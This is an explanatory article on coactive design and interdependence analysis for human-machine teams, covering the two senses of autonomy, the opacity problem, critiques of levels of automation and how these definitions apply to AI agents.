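# Coactive design and interdependence analysis for human-machine teams

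## What problem was coactive design meant to solve?

Coactive design is a method for designing robots and software agents that work with people. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) developed it from about 2010 with Catholijn Jonker and Birna van Riemsdijk of Delft University of Technology and Maarten Sierhuis, formerly of NASA's Ames Research Center. Johnson and his colleagues want designers to begin with how the person and the machine will rely on each other during the task, and to build both the machine's abilities and the person's interface around that. Designers usually begin by asking how much the machine can do on its own.

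Coactive design was meant to close a gap between what people wanted from robots and what engineers knew how to specify. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Coactive Design* that research programmes and military roadmaps of the period called for robots as teammates. Social scientists had models of teamwork, but these were mostly lists of good qualities, such as clear roles and effective communication, and a programmer cannot turn "communicate effectively" into a control algorithm or a screen layout. Engineers' own methods dated from a time when the machine's job was to replace a person, and they dealt mainly with dividing up the work.

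### Dividing up the work

The simplest way to divide work between people and machines is function allocation. The designer lists everything the system has to do and gives each task to whichever party does it better. In 1951 Paul Fitts and colleagues, writing about air navigation and traffic control, listed what people do better and what machines do better, and their list became the standard reference. A designer who applied it to a control tower would give repetitive calculations to the machine and leave the controller to judge unusual cases.

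In supervisory control, a person assigns tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed it in 1978 after studying underwater robots. Nobody could then build a robot able to do a whole undersea job alone, so the operator would set it a piece of work, watch, and step in when something went wrong. (The same report contained the ten-level scale of automation that many later designers adopted.)

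A division of labour that suits one situation may be wrong for the next, so researchers turned to adjustable autonomy, also called sliding autonomy or adaptive automation, in which the division changes while the system is running. A robot might steer itself across open ground and hand the steering back to its operator among rubble. Mixed initiative goes a little further by letting either party start the change. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), a magazine feature, presented the idea as a way past a stale argument between people who wanted software agents to do everything for the user and people who wanted the user in control. Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis on driving robots remotely describes a similar approach, in which help went only from the human to the robot. Fong's robot could ask its operator a question, such as whether the objects ahead were rocks, and if no answer came in time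 it went ahead on its own judgement.

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argued that all these approaches share one fault. Each takes the machine's independence as the benchmark and treats design as a matter of who gets which task, when the difficult part of working together is the coordination that dividing the work creates. Three years later they quoted the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who had noticed that in the assignment problem, "if taken literally, problems of coordination are eliminated". The assignment problem is to find the best match between a list of jobs and a list of workers. The jobs stay the same whoever does them, and how one job turns out doesn't affect what the next one requires.

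Real work seldom divides cleanly between people and machines. Suppose a search team assigns a drone to fly and a person to study the video. She cannot study a picture that swings out of view before she has finished with it, the drone's best route depends on what she has just seen, and each needs a way to inform the other. The designer created these needs by dividing the work, and they were not on the original list of tasks.

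The complaint carries some weight because it came from people who had built adjustable autonomy themselves for years. Johnson and colleagues reported in 2014 that their main difficulty was deciding what to adjust and when, since they could rarely predict how a change would affect the rest of the system. This is still an argument from experience, because the 2011 article offers worked examples but no experiment. The article is also a bit unfair to the engineering tradition, which includes careful methods of task analysis. Hierarchical task analysis breaks a job into subtasks, and cognitive task analysis adds the knowledge and reasoning each subtask needs. In 2014, Johnson and colleagues accepted both as useful and began their own analysis table with a hierarchical task analysis. They objected that people on a team also depend on each other in ways that do not follow from the task.

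### The substitution myth

Automation researchers called one version of the error the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's function without changing anything else about the work. Johnson and colleagues took the idea from *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002).

Aircraft icing shows how automating a task can remove a useful by-product that no designer had listed as a function. When ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, the two sides lose different amounts of lift and the plane tends to roll. A pilot flying by hand notices the problem while correcting for it. An autopilot corrects for it silently until it reaches the limit of what it can do, then hands over to a crew who may not know that anything is wrong. They take over late or badly prepared, and the aircraft lurches. The autopilot did the pilot's task well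 up to that point, but the crew lost the awareness of the ice that a pilot gains from flying by hand.

Automating a function changes the remaining work, sometimes for the better, and the designer has to find out how. Christoffersen and Woods thought that automation needed two properties from the start to be a team player. People had to be able to see what it was doing and would do next, and to redirect it easily when they needed to. Coactive design keeps both properties, under the names observability and directability.

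### Joint activity and common ground

The group drew on the study of language to explain what coordination consists of. Clark (1996), in *Using language*, argued that talking is a joint action, something two or more people do in coordination with each other. He compared it to a waltz. If Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers danced the same steps in separate rooms, each would be dancing correctly, but there would be no waltz. Similarly, a pianist in a duet plays notes she could practise alone, but she also listens to her partner, adjusts her timing, and gives her partner something to follow. Clark observed that what goes on inside a person may be very different in a solo and a duet, even when the actions look identical. Johnson and colleagues took this to mean that a robot that can do its own part alone has met only some of its requirements, because it also needs abilities for dealing with its partner.

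Clark's other contribution was the idea of common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people think they share. If Alan points at a pavement and asks Barbara whether she saw his dog run by, she can answer because they both see where he is pointing and know what a dog is and what sort of reply he wants. People rely on common ground constantly, mostly without noticing.

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, a book chapter that appeared the following year, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended these ideas from conversation to work. The psychologist Gary Klein wrote it with Feltovich, Bradshaw and David Woods, a specialist in how people work with complex systems. They were wary of relying on conversation alone, since it has no plan and no leader, so they also looked at relay races, road traffic and high school football coaching. They call an activity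 joint when the parties intend to work together and what each does depends in some significant way on what the other does. Two researchers who each write half a paper and staple the halves together are working in parallel rather than jointly. Drivers on a motorway coordinate all the time, though their only common goal is to get home safely.

According to Klein and colleagues, such coordination depends on the parties being able to predict and redirect each other and having enough common ground. A relay runner can shout the single word "stick" to tell the next runner to reach back and take the baton because they learned the signal over months of training. Common ground includes the shared knowledge the parties started with, what has happened so far, and the present state of the activity. It decays, so the parties have to keep checking and repairing it.

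Joint activity rests on a usually unspoken agreement that the authors call the Basic Compact. Each party agrees to put some effort into coordination, to give up some of its own short-term aims for the joint one, and to give notice before dropping out. In their example, Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car. If Alice has agreed to this, she drives more slowly than she would alone, avoids complicated short cuts and does not run a light that would leave Bob behind. If a third person arranged it and Bob is unsure whether Alice agreed, a few odd turns down side streets may persuade him that she is lost. He gives up and she circles back to look for him, even though both may have driven well.

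### The ten challenges

In a short 2004 article, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw, Feltovich and IHMC's Robert Hoffman considered whether a machine could keep such an agreement. Coactive design draws most directly on their ten challenges, and the 2014 method paper sorts eight of them under three requirements: observability (others can see and interpret a party's state), predictability (others can plan around its actions) and directability (the parties can influence one another).

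| | What the machine, or its designer, must manage | Place in coactive design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter into a Basic Compact and help maintain common ground | Predictability |
| 2 | Model the other parties' intentions and actions | Predictability |
| 3 | Be predictable, and predict others | Predictability |
| 4 | Accept direction | Directability |
| 5 | Make its status and intentions obvious | Observability |
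| 6 | Notice and interpret others' signals | Observability |
| 7 | Negotiate goals | Directability |
| 8 | Use planning technology that allows give and take | Assumed throughout |
| 9 | Help manage the team's attention | Observability |
| 10 | Help keep the cost of coordination down | Not directly addressed |

Some of these conflict. People quickly trust a simple mechanism whose workings they can see, but a machine that adapts to its operator becomes harder to predict, and the operator may then stop adapting to it. Drawing attention to trouble is also difficult. Engineers usually rely on an alarm that goes off when some quantity crosses a threshold, but a fixed threshold doesn't account for the situation, so the alarm tends to come too early or too late. A well-coordinated human colleague would notice that someone was struggling before anything had failed.

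Shared displays do not solve the problem either. In an army exercise the researchers observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared screen. Everyone had access to the information, but the brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had seen it. He telephoned the man to make sure, which was an aide's job.

*Ten Challenges* makes fairly modest claims about how far a theory about people can apply to machines. It says that no automation existing or in prospect in 2004 could enter fully into the sort of compact that people make. The best possibility it offers is an agent that takes part as a young child or a novice does, literal-minded and poor at anticipating. It also cites an argument by Woods and Charles Billings that people and machines will always be unequal at coordination. Machines have become much better with language since then, so the remark about literal-mindedness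 is dated, but the question of who notices whose trouble in time to help is still much more relevant.

Like the older lists of teamwork qualities, the ten challenges were too general to guide someone building a system. An engineer who reads that agents must be directable still does not know which of a robot's forty subtasks a person should be able to interrupt, or how. Coactive design tried to turn these general requirements into specific ones for each subtask. It did least well with the tenth challenge, which concerns the effort that coordination takes. Every status message and request for confirmation takes somebody's time, and in 2014 Johnson and colleagues answered only that their analysis helps designers put effort where it is most likely to be useful, though they did warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little.

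### From space robots to a design method

IHMC's work leading to coactive design began in space research. Bradshaw, Sierhuis and colleagues (2000) described the Personal Satellite Assistant, a softball-sized flying robot for use inside crewed spacecraft, and planned its behaviour around a simulation of how astronauts work and a set of software rules for teamwork. By 2004 the group was running field trials in which people and robots explored simulated planetary surfaces. Communication often broke down, and the software agents could handle only one request at a time. *Teamwork-Centered Autonomy for Extended Human-Agent Interaction in Space Applications*, by Bradshaw, Acquisti and colleagues, proposed that designers build every part of an autonomous system for give and take with people. Johnson was already among the co-authors. But the paper also judged systems partly by their "neglect time",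 the time between one human interaction and the next. That measure favours robots that can operate without human interaction, which fits poorly with what the group argued six years later.

*Coactive design*, an eight-page conference paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010), introduced the name. A longer version, *The fundamental principle of coactive design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), grew out of workshops in Toronto in May 2010. The principle is that interdependence must shape autonomy. Johnson was by then a researcher at IHMC and a doctoral student at Delft, where Jonker headed the group working on interaction between people and machines. The article against levels of autonomy, with Hoffman as an additional author, followed in the May/June 2011 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*.

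Coactive design was mostly a position until the 2014 paper in the *Journal of Human-Robot Interaction* turned it into a procedure. The paper defined interdependence, presented a model of the human-robot system and the analysis table, and described IHMC's entry in a simulated robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Later work has added tools around the table, including diagrams of the alternative ways a team can do a job.

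## In what two senses can a machine be autonomous?

In 2011 Johnson and colleagues separated two meanings of "autonomous". Self-sufficiency is how far a machine can do its task without outside help, and self-directedness is how far it is free from outside control while doing it. They illustrated the difference with a robot vacuum cleaner, which can clean a room without help, and a Mars rover, which can't move far without an instruction from Earth because NASA's engineers keep tight control of it.

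Everyday speech uses "autonomous" in both senses. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) noted in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that the French call a person *autonome* who can live independently, while an autonomous region is one that governs itself. A machine can be autonomous in either sense without the other. For example, a robot might be able to do every step of a job but start only when a person asks for the job and approves the plan. Johnson and colleagues observed that one could call such a machine fully autonomous, since it can do all the work, or not autonomous at all, since a person directs everything it does.

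A request for "more autonomy" can cause trouble because it is ambiguous. An engineer can meet it by improving the machine, which may take years, or a manager can meet it the same day by telling staff to stop checking the machine's work. Bradshaw and colleagues stressed that only people are accountable for the results and decide how much authority to delegate, so improving a machine does not give it more freedom to act until somebody allows it.

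### What a machine can do and what it may do

The group had worked out the distinction in detail some years earlier. Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, wanted software that could change an agent's autonomy while the agent was running, so they had to state exactly what the software would change. They described autonomy through sets of actions:

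- Potential actions are all those that the system's designers have described, for every party involved.
- Possible actions are the potential ones that somebody could carry out in the present circumstances.
- Performable actions are the possible ones that a particular party has the ability and resources to carry out.
- Permitted actions are those that the rules in force allow that party.
- Obligated actions are those that the rules require of it.

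An action is available to a party if it is possible and permitted. It is achievable if it is also performable. A party's self-sufficiency depends on which actions it can perform, and its permissions and obligations limit its self-directedness.

Suppose a robot carries samples and supplies around a hospital. Its designers have described 20 actions for the robot and the staff together, and these are the potential actions. Today a broken lift and a closed corridor rule out six, which leaves 14 possible. Of those 14, the robot can perform nine, and hospital rules permit it ten, which are the available actions. Only six are both performable and available, and so achievable. The robot is able to do three others that the rules forbid, such as carrying controlled drugs, and is permitted to do four that it cannot perform, such as fetching boxes from a high shelf.

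Each change below starts from that position and makes two more actions achievable.

| | Possible | Performable | Available | Achievable | Can but may not | May but cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 14 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Fit an arm that reaches the shelves | 14 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Lift the ban on two actions it can already do | 14 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Repair the lift, which reopens two actions it can and may do | 16 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

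If autonomy were measured only by the actions a robot can achieve, adding the arm, ending the ban and repairing the lift would all count as the same gain. But only the arm improved the robot itself. Ending the ban changed only the rules, and repairing the lift changed only the robot's surroundings.

The 2004 model allows for all these kinds of adjustment, and each can go wrong. If permissions are too wide, the robot will attempt things it cannot do. If they are too narrow, the hospital has paid for abilities it doesn't use. Capabilities can also fall, and when a sensor fails but the permissions stay the same, a rule that was sensible becomes dangerous. Possibilities may change without anyone deciding to change them, as when a corridor closes and a required delivery can no longer happen.

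A robot can have too many obligations or too few. Suppose the rules require a hospital robot to do five things, including fetching a box from a high shelf, and it can't do them all. Staff who rely on it may find out late. The hospital could drop the obligation to fetch the box, move the deadline or give the job to a porter. A capable robot with too few obligations stands idle. An obligation can also reduce the robot's freedom, for instance if it has to ask a nurse before each delivery.

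Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues advised whoever makes the adjustments to keep what an agent may do within what it can probably achieve, and to let it act as it sees fit within those limits. They did not offer a way to score autonomy, and the counts in the example are not a score either, since a single permission to hand out drugs matters more than ten permissions to use corridors. They also recognised that two parties can sometimes achieve together what neither can alone. For example, a nurse could lift the box down onto the robot's tray. But their model treats a partner mainly as another way to extend what an agent can do, and it has no separate set for the work of coordinating with that partner.

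### The four corners

By 2011 the group had concluded that matching a machine's freedom to its ability was not enough. *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) illustrates why with a grid that has self-sufficiency on one axis, self-directedness on the other, and a typical problem in each corner.

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
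|---|---|---|
| High self-directedness | Over-trusted | Opaque |
| Low self-directedness | Burden | Under-used |

A machine with little autonomy in either sense is a burden, because someone has to tell it what to do at every step and often has to help it as well. In coactive design, burden means the work a person must do to manage a machine partner. Reducing that work is the usual reason for building autonomous machines.

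People over-trust a machine when they give it the freedom to act in situations it isn't capable of handling. For example, they might let a hospital robot move through a crowded ward when it can't reliably detect a child.

Bradshaw and colleagues class a machine that is capable but not free as under-used, and they give the early Mars rovers as an example. NASA did not fully use the rovers' abilities for autonomous action because the consequences of failure would have been so serious. A sizeable team of engineers managed them in detail instead. This may have been a sensible choice, although the label "under-used" implies a mistake. Nobody can go and free a rover stuck in sand on Mars, so a small chance of error that would be fine for a vacuum cleaner could be unacceptable for a rover. The grid has no axis for how serious a failure would be, which makes it hard to tell whether a machine is under-used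 or sensibly restricted.

According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the designer's main job is to raise a machine's ability and freedom together, moving diagonally across the grid from the burden corner towards the opposite one. This is close to the 2004 advice. The group's distinctive claim is that even a machine that can do its work, and is allowed to, tends to have a problem they call opacity, meaning that the people working with it cannot stay aware enough of its state and actions to work well with it.

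Suppose the hospital robot is able and permitted to do everything on its list. A nurse needs a blood sample to reach the laboratory by noon, and she does not know whether the robot has collected it. She can walk down the corridor to look, or take the sample herself, in which case the robot will arrive at an empty tray. Either way, the robot has caused her extra work without making an error or breaking a rule.

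Changing the machine's ability or freedom helps with the other three problems but not with opacity. Restricting or improving the machine deals with over-trust, more freedom deals with under-use, and more of both ability and freedom relieves the burden. An opaque machine is already both able and free, and more of either may make the opacity worse. A person who directs a machine step by step knows what it is doing because she has just told it what to do. Each decision that moves to the machine removes some of that knowledge, unless the designer gives her another way to get it. The remedy is to make the machine observable, predictable and directable. Johnson and colleagues warned that "opacity" is a slightly narrow word for this problem, since a person may have trouble predicting or directing the machine even when the information is on the screen.

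Others had already made this observation. In 1990 the design researcher Donald Norman complained of "silent automation", and David Woods used "strong silent automation" for capable machines that communicate too little. The coactive design group added that the problem arises at the point engineers were trying to reach.

Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2011 that teams with well-matched machines "frequently encounter" opacity, though plainly some don't. Opacity does harm when the activity is joint. Most owners of a robot vacuum cleaner have little idea which room it will clean next, but this rarely matters because they aren't planning their own work around it.

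The definition also has a weakness. It refers to awareness sufficient for good team performance, so if a team does badly because it lacks awareness, its machine is opaque by definition. To show that opacity lowers performance, a researcher has to measure awareness separately. The group's 2012 experiment with a simulated block-moving task did this by asking people to rank how aware they felt.

Opacity also makes the other corners harder to recognise. The autopilot in the icing example starts out able and free, and drifts towards the over-trusted corner as the ice builds up. The crew can't reduce its freedom in time if they can't see that it is nearing the limit of its ability.

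### Rival accounts of autonomy

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi defined autonomy through dependence. In his account, as summarised in *Test Agents* (2018), a paper about software testing, an agent is not autonomous from another with respect to a task if it lacks the means for the task and depends on the other agent to supply them. This definition is more exact than "self-sufficient" because it specifies whom the agent depends on and for what. The hospital robot may depend on the nurses for the high shelf but on nobody for the corridors. These dependencies can also change over time, for instance when the robot's battery runs low.

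If a permission counts as one of the means, Castelfranchi's definition covers both senses, since a robot that needs approval depends on whoever gives it. But he and Rino Falcone also treated freedom as a subject in itself in *Towards a Theory of Delegation for Agent-Based Systems* (1998), which distinguished handing over a fully specified action from handing over a goal and leaving the method open. For example, the hospital could give the robot an exact route, or tell it only to get the sample to the laboratory by noon. This distinction describes freedom more finely than a list of permitted actions does, because it shows how much discretion an agent has within one task.

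Bradshaw and colleagues contrasted two chapters from the same book on agent autonomy. Sviatoslav Brainov and Henry Hexmoor treated autonomy as a matter of degree, the relative independence of an agent from its surroundings or its social group. Michael Luck and his colleagues were dissatisfied with a relative definition and set a much stricter test, which requires an agent to generate its own goals. By that test, neither the vacuum cleaner nor the rover is autonomous, because people gave them their goals.

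The goal test does not clearly belong to either sense. Bradshaw and colleagues took it as a sign that Luck's group thought of autonomy as self-sufficiency, because the test is absolute. *Test Agents*, however, defines self-directedness as the ability to decide one's own goals, and this seems the better fit, because choosing a goal is a way of being free from direction. The test does capture a distinction that the two senses can hide, since a machine may be completely free to decide how to do a job but not which job to do. It is less useful for designing a team, because almost every machine fails it and a partner that invents its own goals might find it harder to keep the Basic Compact.

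The most thorough survey of usage in robotics is Kim, Anthis and Sebo's *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (2024). It covers 500 papers from four leading conferences and journals on human-robot interaction, all with some form of the word "autonomous" in the title, abstract or keywords. In 238 of the papers, the word was only a label for a robot. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of these used the word for what Kim and colleagues call operational autonomy, the extent to which a robot runs without a human operator's involvement.

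Kim and colleagues' taxonomy has six forms of autonomy, one of which is operational autonomy. Intentional autonomy is how far the robot acts towards goals while it runs, and shared autonomy is the region where both the person and the robot act towards goals. Non-deterministic autonomy concerns what people settled before the robot started, and cognitive and physical autonomy concern how independently the robot thinks and moves. Kim and colleagues put operational and intentional autonomy on separate axes because they rejected the common assumption that 90% human involvement leaves 10% for the robot. A remotely driven robot and a swarm of drones may both need close attention from an operator, but the drones also do a lot on their own.

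These axes differ from those of the coactive design grid, though they look similar. Operational autonomy measures whether a person stepped in. A person may stay out because the robot needs no help, because nobody gave her the authority to interfere, or because she has stopped paying attention, and the robot gets the same score in each case. An observer can count interventions, however, and would find it much harder to tell what a robot could have done if people had let it.

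Kim and colleagues also gave a good reason to care about definitions. One study had found that people trust a robot more as its autonomy increases, and another that they trust it less. Kim and colleagues suggested that both might be right, because the first seems to have measured autonomy by how little people intervened, and the second by the robot's mental abilities. They also reviewed work on human autonomy, in which psychologists who study motivation list autonomy and competence as separate needs, so self-sufficiency isn't a kind of autonomy in that usage.

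### Definitions for AI agents

The same ambiguity has come back with AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as writing software or doing research online. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes a 1995 definition by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings that mostly describes self-directedness. Under this definition, autonomous agents operate without the direct intervention of humans or others and have some control over their own actions.

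*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates ability from freedom. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a choice that developers make after the agent's capabilities are fixed. It illustrates this with five versions of one agent, all with the same model, tools and request, which is for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. The user is in turn an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and an observer. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan and take over its work at any time, while a consultant may only be able to comment, pause the agent and ask for changes. On the grid, the agent's ability stays the same across the five versions while its freedom increases.

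Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision. On their scale, the user has fewer ways to take over as the agent acts more independently. Coactive design would separate the two. A designer could build an agent that works alone for hours and that its user can still interrupt, inspect and redirect at any moment.

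The distinction is blurrier in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They begin with two philosophical ideas, freedom from external constraint and the capacity to pursue goals without assistance, which come close to self-directedness and self-sufficiency. They then combine the two in a scale adapted from one for driverless cars. At level 3 of 5, an agent can do most tasks independently but relies on its principal, the person it acts for, for critical decisions. At level 5, it can do every task without oversight or control. It isn't clear where to place an agent that could manage all of a company's payments but needs approval for each one, since its ability would put it at the top and the oversight would put it much lower. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do rate other properties separately, including how far an agent can affect its environment, how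 many kinds of task it handles and how complex its goals are. On the goal complexity scale, only agents at the highest level generate their own goals without limit.

In their survey *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) use the OECD's definition of autonomy as an agent's ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. This definition combines both senses, one in "ability" and the other in "independently". Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which test how well an agent completes tasks. These benchmarks can show that an agent is able to work alone, but not whether anyone lets it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025) proposes scoring the code that runs the agent instead. This method should come closer to measuring self-directedness, because the code can show, for example, whether the agent must stop for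 approval.

A finding by the AI company Anthropic shows why it helps to measure both. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in the longest sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the time the agent worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, even when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than they were exercising, which would put them in the under-used corner. Session length is an indirect measure, since people may also have been setting longer tasks, but it could hardly have grown so steadily if it depended on ability alone.

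### Are two dimensions enough?

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote that autonomy has "at least" two dimensions. The two they described, self-sufficiency and self-directedness, both depend on the task. A thermostat is self-sufficient and self-directed at keeping a room warm, but nobody would expect it to cope outdoors in Antarctica. Johnson and colleagues made the same point with the cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest for driverless vehicles. A car that finished the course was fully autonomous at driving that course but not at buying groceries, and a car that failed in traffic would count as fully autonomous if the task were only to follow an empty road. A machine's place on the grid therefore depends on the task and the situation, and it may change during a job.

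A more serious gap concerns the group's own main claim. The grid labels one corner opaque, but machines in that corner vary in how opaque they are. Suppose two hospital robots have equal abilities and equal freedom. One shows the nurses which sample it will collect next and lets them change the order, and the other does neither. Both sit at the same point on the grid, yet only the second is opaque. Ability and freedom are enough to distinguish machines that need more engineering, more supervision or less supervision. To tell the two robots apart, a designer also has to look at how each one interacts with the nurses.

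## Are levels of automation a poor guide for designers?

A level of automation is a step on a scale that ranks designs by how much the machine decides and does without the person. In 2011 Johnson and colleagues objected that designers treated such a scale as a target. They looked for the right level for a robot and then built whatever abilities that level called for. Most of these scales descend from one in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a 188-page review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Designers usually meet it in a condensed form:

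| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then goes ahead |
| 7 | Goes ahead, then always informs the person |
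| 8 | Goes ahead, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Goes ahead, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Sheridan and Verplank's original was a three-page table, and its title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". For each level, it showed what the person and the computer each did, with arrows showing which action led to which. The condensed list has no arrows, no column for the person and no reminder that it covers only one decision. Sheridan and Verplank also expected smarter computers to increase the need for good interaction between people and machines. In 2000, Sheridan remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

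In the same year Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied levels separately to four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. For example, an underwater robot inspecting a pipeline might use sonar to pick out objects automatically and software to identify one of them as a leaking valve, while the operator decides whether to close the valve and works the arm by hand. This robot has a high level of automation for acquisition and analysis and a low one for decision and action. Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. That claim is much stronger than any in the 1978 table, and most of the later dispute is about whether it is true.

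### Six problems

Johnson and colleagues drew their own version of level 6 to explain their objections. In it, the computer finds the options, selects one and carries it out. The person asks for the options, asks the computer to choose, approves the choice, and can ask afterwards what happened.

They complained first that the scale mixes taskwork with teamwork. Taskwork includes finding options, choosing one and starting the action. Teamwork includes asking, approving and reporting, which manage how the two parties rely on each other. A step up the scale may therefore mean that the machine does more, or only that it tells the person less. This is clearest from level 7 to level 10, where the machine does much the same taskwork but tells the person less about it. Moving up those levels therefore adds little ability and makes the machine considerably more opaque. The four types of function separate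 some kinds of taskwork, but Johnson and colleagues replied that these types still leave out how the parties depend on each other.

The levels also don't form a reliable order. Software that picks three sites out of 200 for a rescue team to choose from, and never shows the team the others, is at level 3. Software that recommends one site, shows the whole list and waits for approval is at level 5, though it leaves the team with more control. Level 6 is similarly misleading, because six out of ten suggests a semi-autonomous machine. The machine in Johnson and colleagues' example does all the taskwork but acts only at the person's bidding, so it is fully self-sufficient and not at all self-directed. The example fits the usual wording of level 6 less well, because a machine that goes ahead unless somebody stops it has some freedom.

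A third problem is that researchers took a scale for one decision and applied it to whole jobs, in which a machine makes many decisions of different kinds. The scale also assumes that only the person can request something and only the computer can report, so the person is always a supervisor who starts tasks and monitors them. Fong's robot, which asked its operator whether the objects ahead were rocks, does not clearly fit any level of the scale.

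Fourth, the levels encourage people to think of an activity as a neat sequence. At level 6 the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". For that to work, the person has to follow the computer's actions as they happen and have some way to stop them. Johnson and colleagues pointed out that the diagram contains no stop function.

Their fifth objection was that levels do not help with the problems designers of human-machine teams will increasingly face, such as the ten challenges of making automation a team player. Making a robot more independent does not make it easier to direct or predict. The objection is correct, but it concerns what the scale omits, and a scale can omit a lot and still be useful.

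The last problem matters most to engineers, who get very little guidance from a level. Johnson and colleagues asked what would happen if the level 6 computer chose an option as soon as it had listed them, instead of waiting for the person to ask. Its level would rise, but a designer working only with levels would have to build both versions and compare them to find out whether the system had improved. A designer who had thought about how the person and the computer rely on each other could predict beforehand that the person would lose control over when the computer chooses and would no longer see the options it chose from.

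Several of these objections apply more to the condensed list, or to how people used it, than to the 1978 table. Johnson and colleagues make this point themselves, and praise the original table for showing two parties with dependencies between them. The objections about order and guidance are harder to dismiss, because they would apply to any single scale.

### Seven myths

Two years later Bradshaw and colleagues placed levels in a longer list of mistakes. They wrote *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* in response to a 2012 report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The myths are these:

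1. Autonomy is a single dimension.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning the development of new systems.
3. Autonomy is a "widget", a component that a buyer can order and install. Bradshaw and colleagues think of it as a relation between the machine, the work and the situation.
4. Autonomous systems are autonomous. No machine or person is competent at everything. People think of a Navy SEAL as highly autonomous, but he depends on his team, and the team depends on the rest of the Navy.
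5. Full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to work together. NASA designed its Remote Agent software for distant spacecraft, where radio delays kept people from helping in time, and researchers then pursued the same independence in places where people were close by.
6. Machines are simple substitutes for people, or multiply what people can do. In fact they change the work. A writer with a computer may finish an essay faster than one with a pencil, but needs different skills and is stuck when the power fails.
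7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable. When new technology makes a task easier, organisations tend to use the slack to demand more work, or faster work. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel call this the law of stretched systems.

The article adds the task force's findings to the earlier list of problems with levels. Several organisations had offered the task force definitions of levels to guide future designs. The members, who were retired senior officers, technologists and academics, overwhelmingly found such definitions irrelevant to the real problems and recommended that the department stop debating them. They reasoned that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that each may divide the work between person and machine differently. A vehicle therefore has no single level. The levels are also not stages of increasing difficulty that an engineering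 programme can complete one by one.

Bradshaw and colleagues also argued that levels are not human-centred, because designers who use them still need a separate reminder that machines should be usable and understandable. The article contains no experiments and presents the task force's expert judgement of levels as milestones in military planning. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) later made a related case to people who buy such systems in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*. They warned that automation gives operators the new work of monitoring and coordinating with the machine, for which they need thorough training.

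### The 2018 exchange

Researchers who had spent years on levels of automation answered their critics in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, an industrial engineer, wrote the lead article. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he acknowledged several criticisms, for example that levels do not identify who is responsible for what the system does. He thought the remedy was more detail. In his later slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019), he wanted each level to come with a description of people's performance, workload and situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next), both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong.

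Mica Endsley, who has studied situation awareness since the 1980s, defended levels as one design choice among several. In her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, the level for a given task can shift as needs change. Her best argument for caring about levels is the "automation conundrum" she describes in *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017). As a machine becomes more capable and reliable, its operators become less aware of what is going on and less able to take over when they must. This resembles the opacity problem from the previous section, but it also gives a reason to think that the amount of automation matters in itself, and that better machines will make things worse unless designers intervene. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens likewise argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could meet some of Kaber's concerns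 about its usefulness in design.

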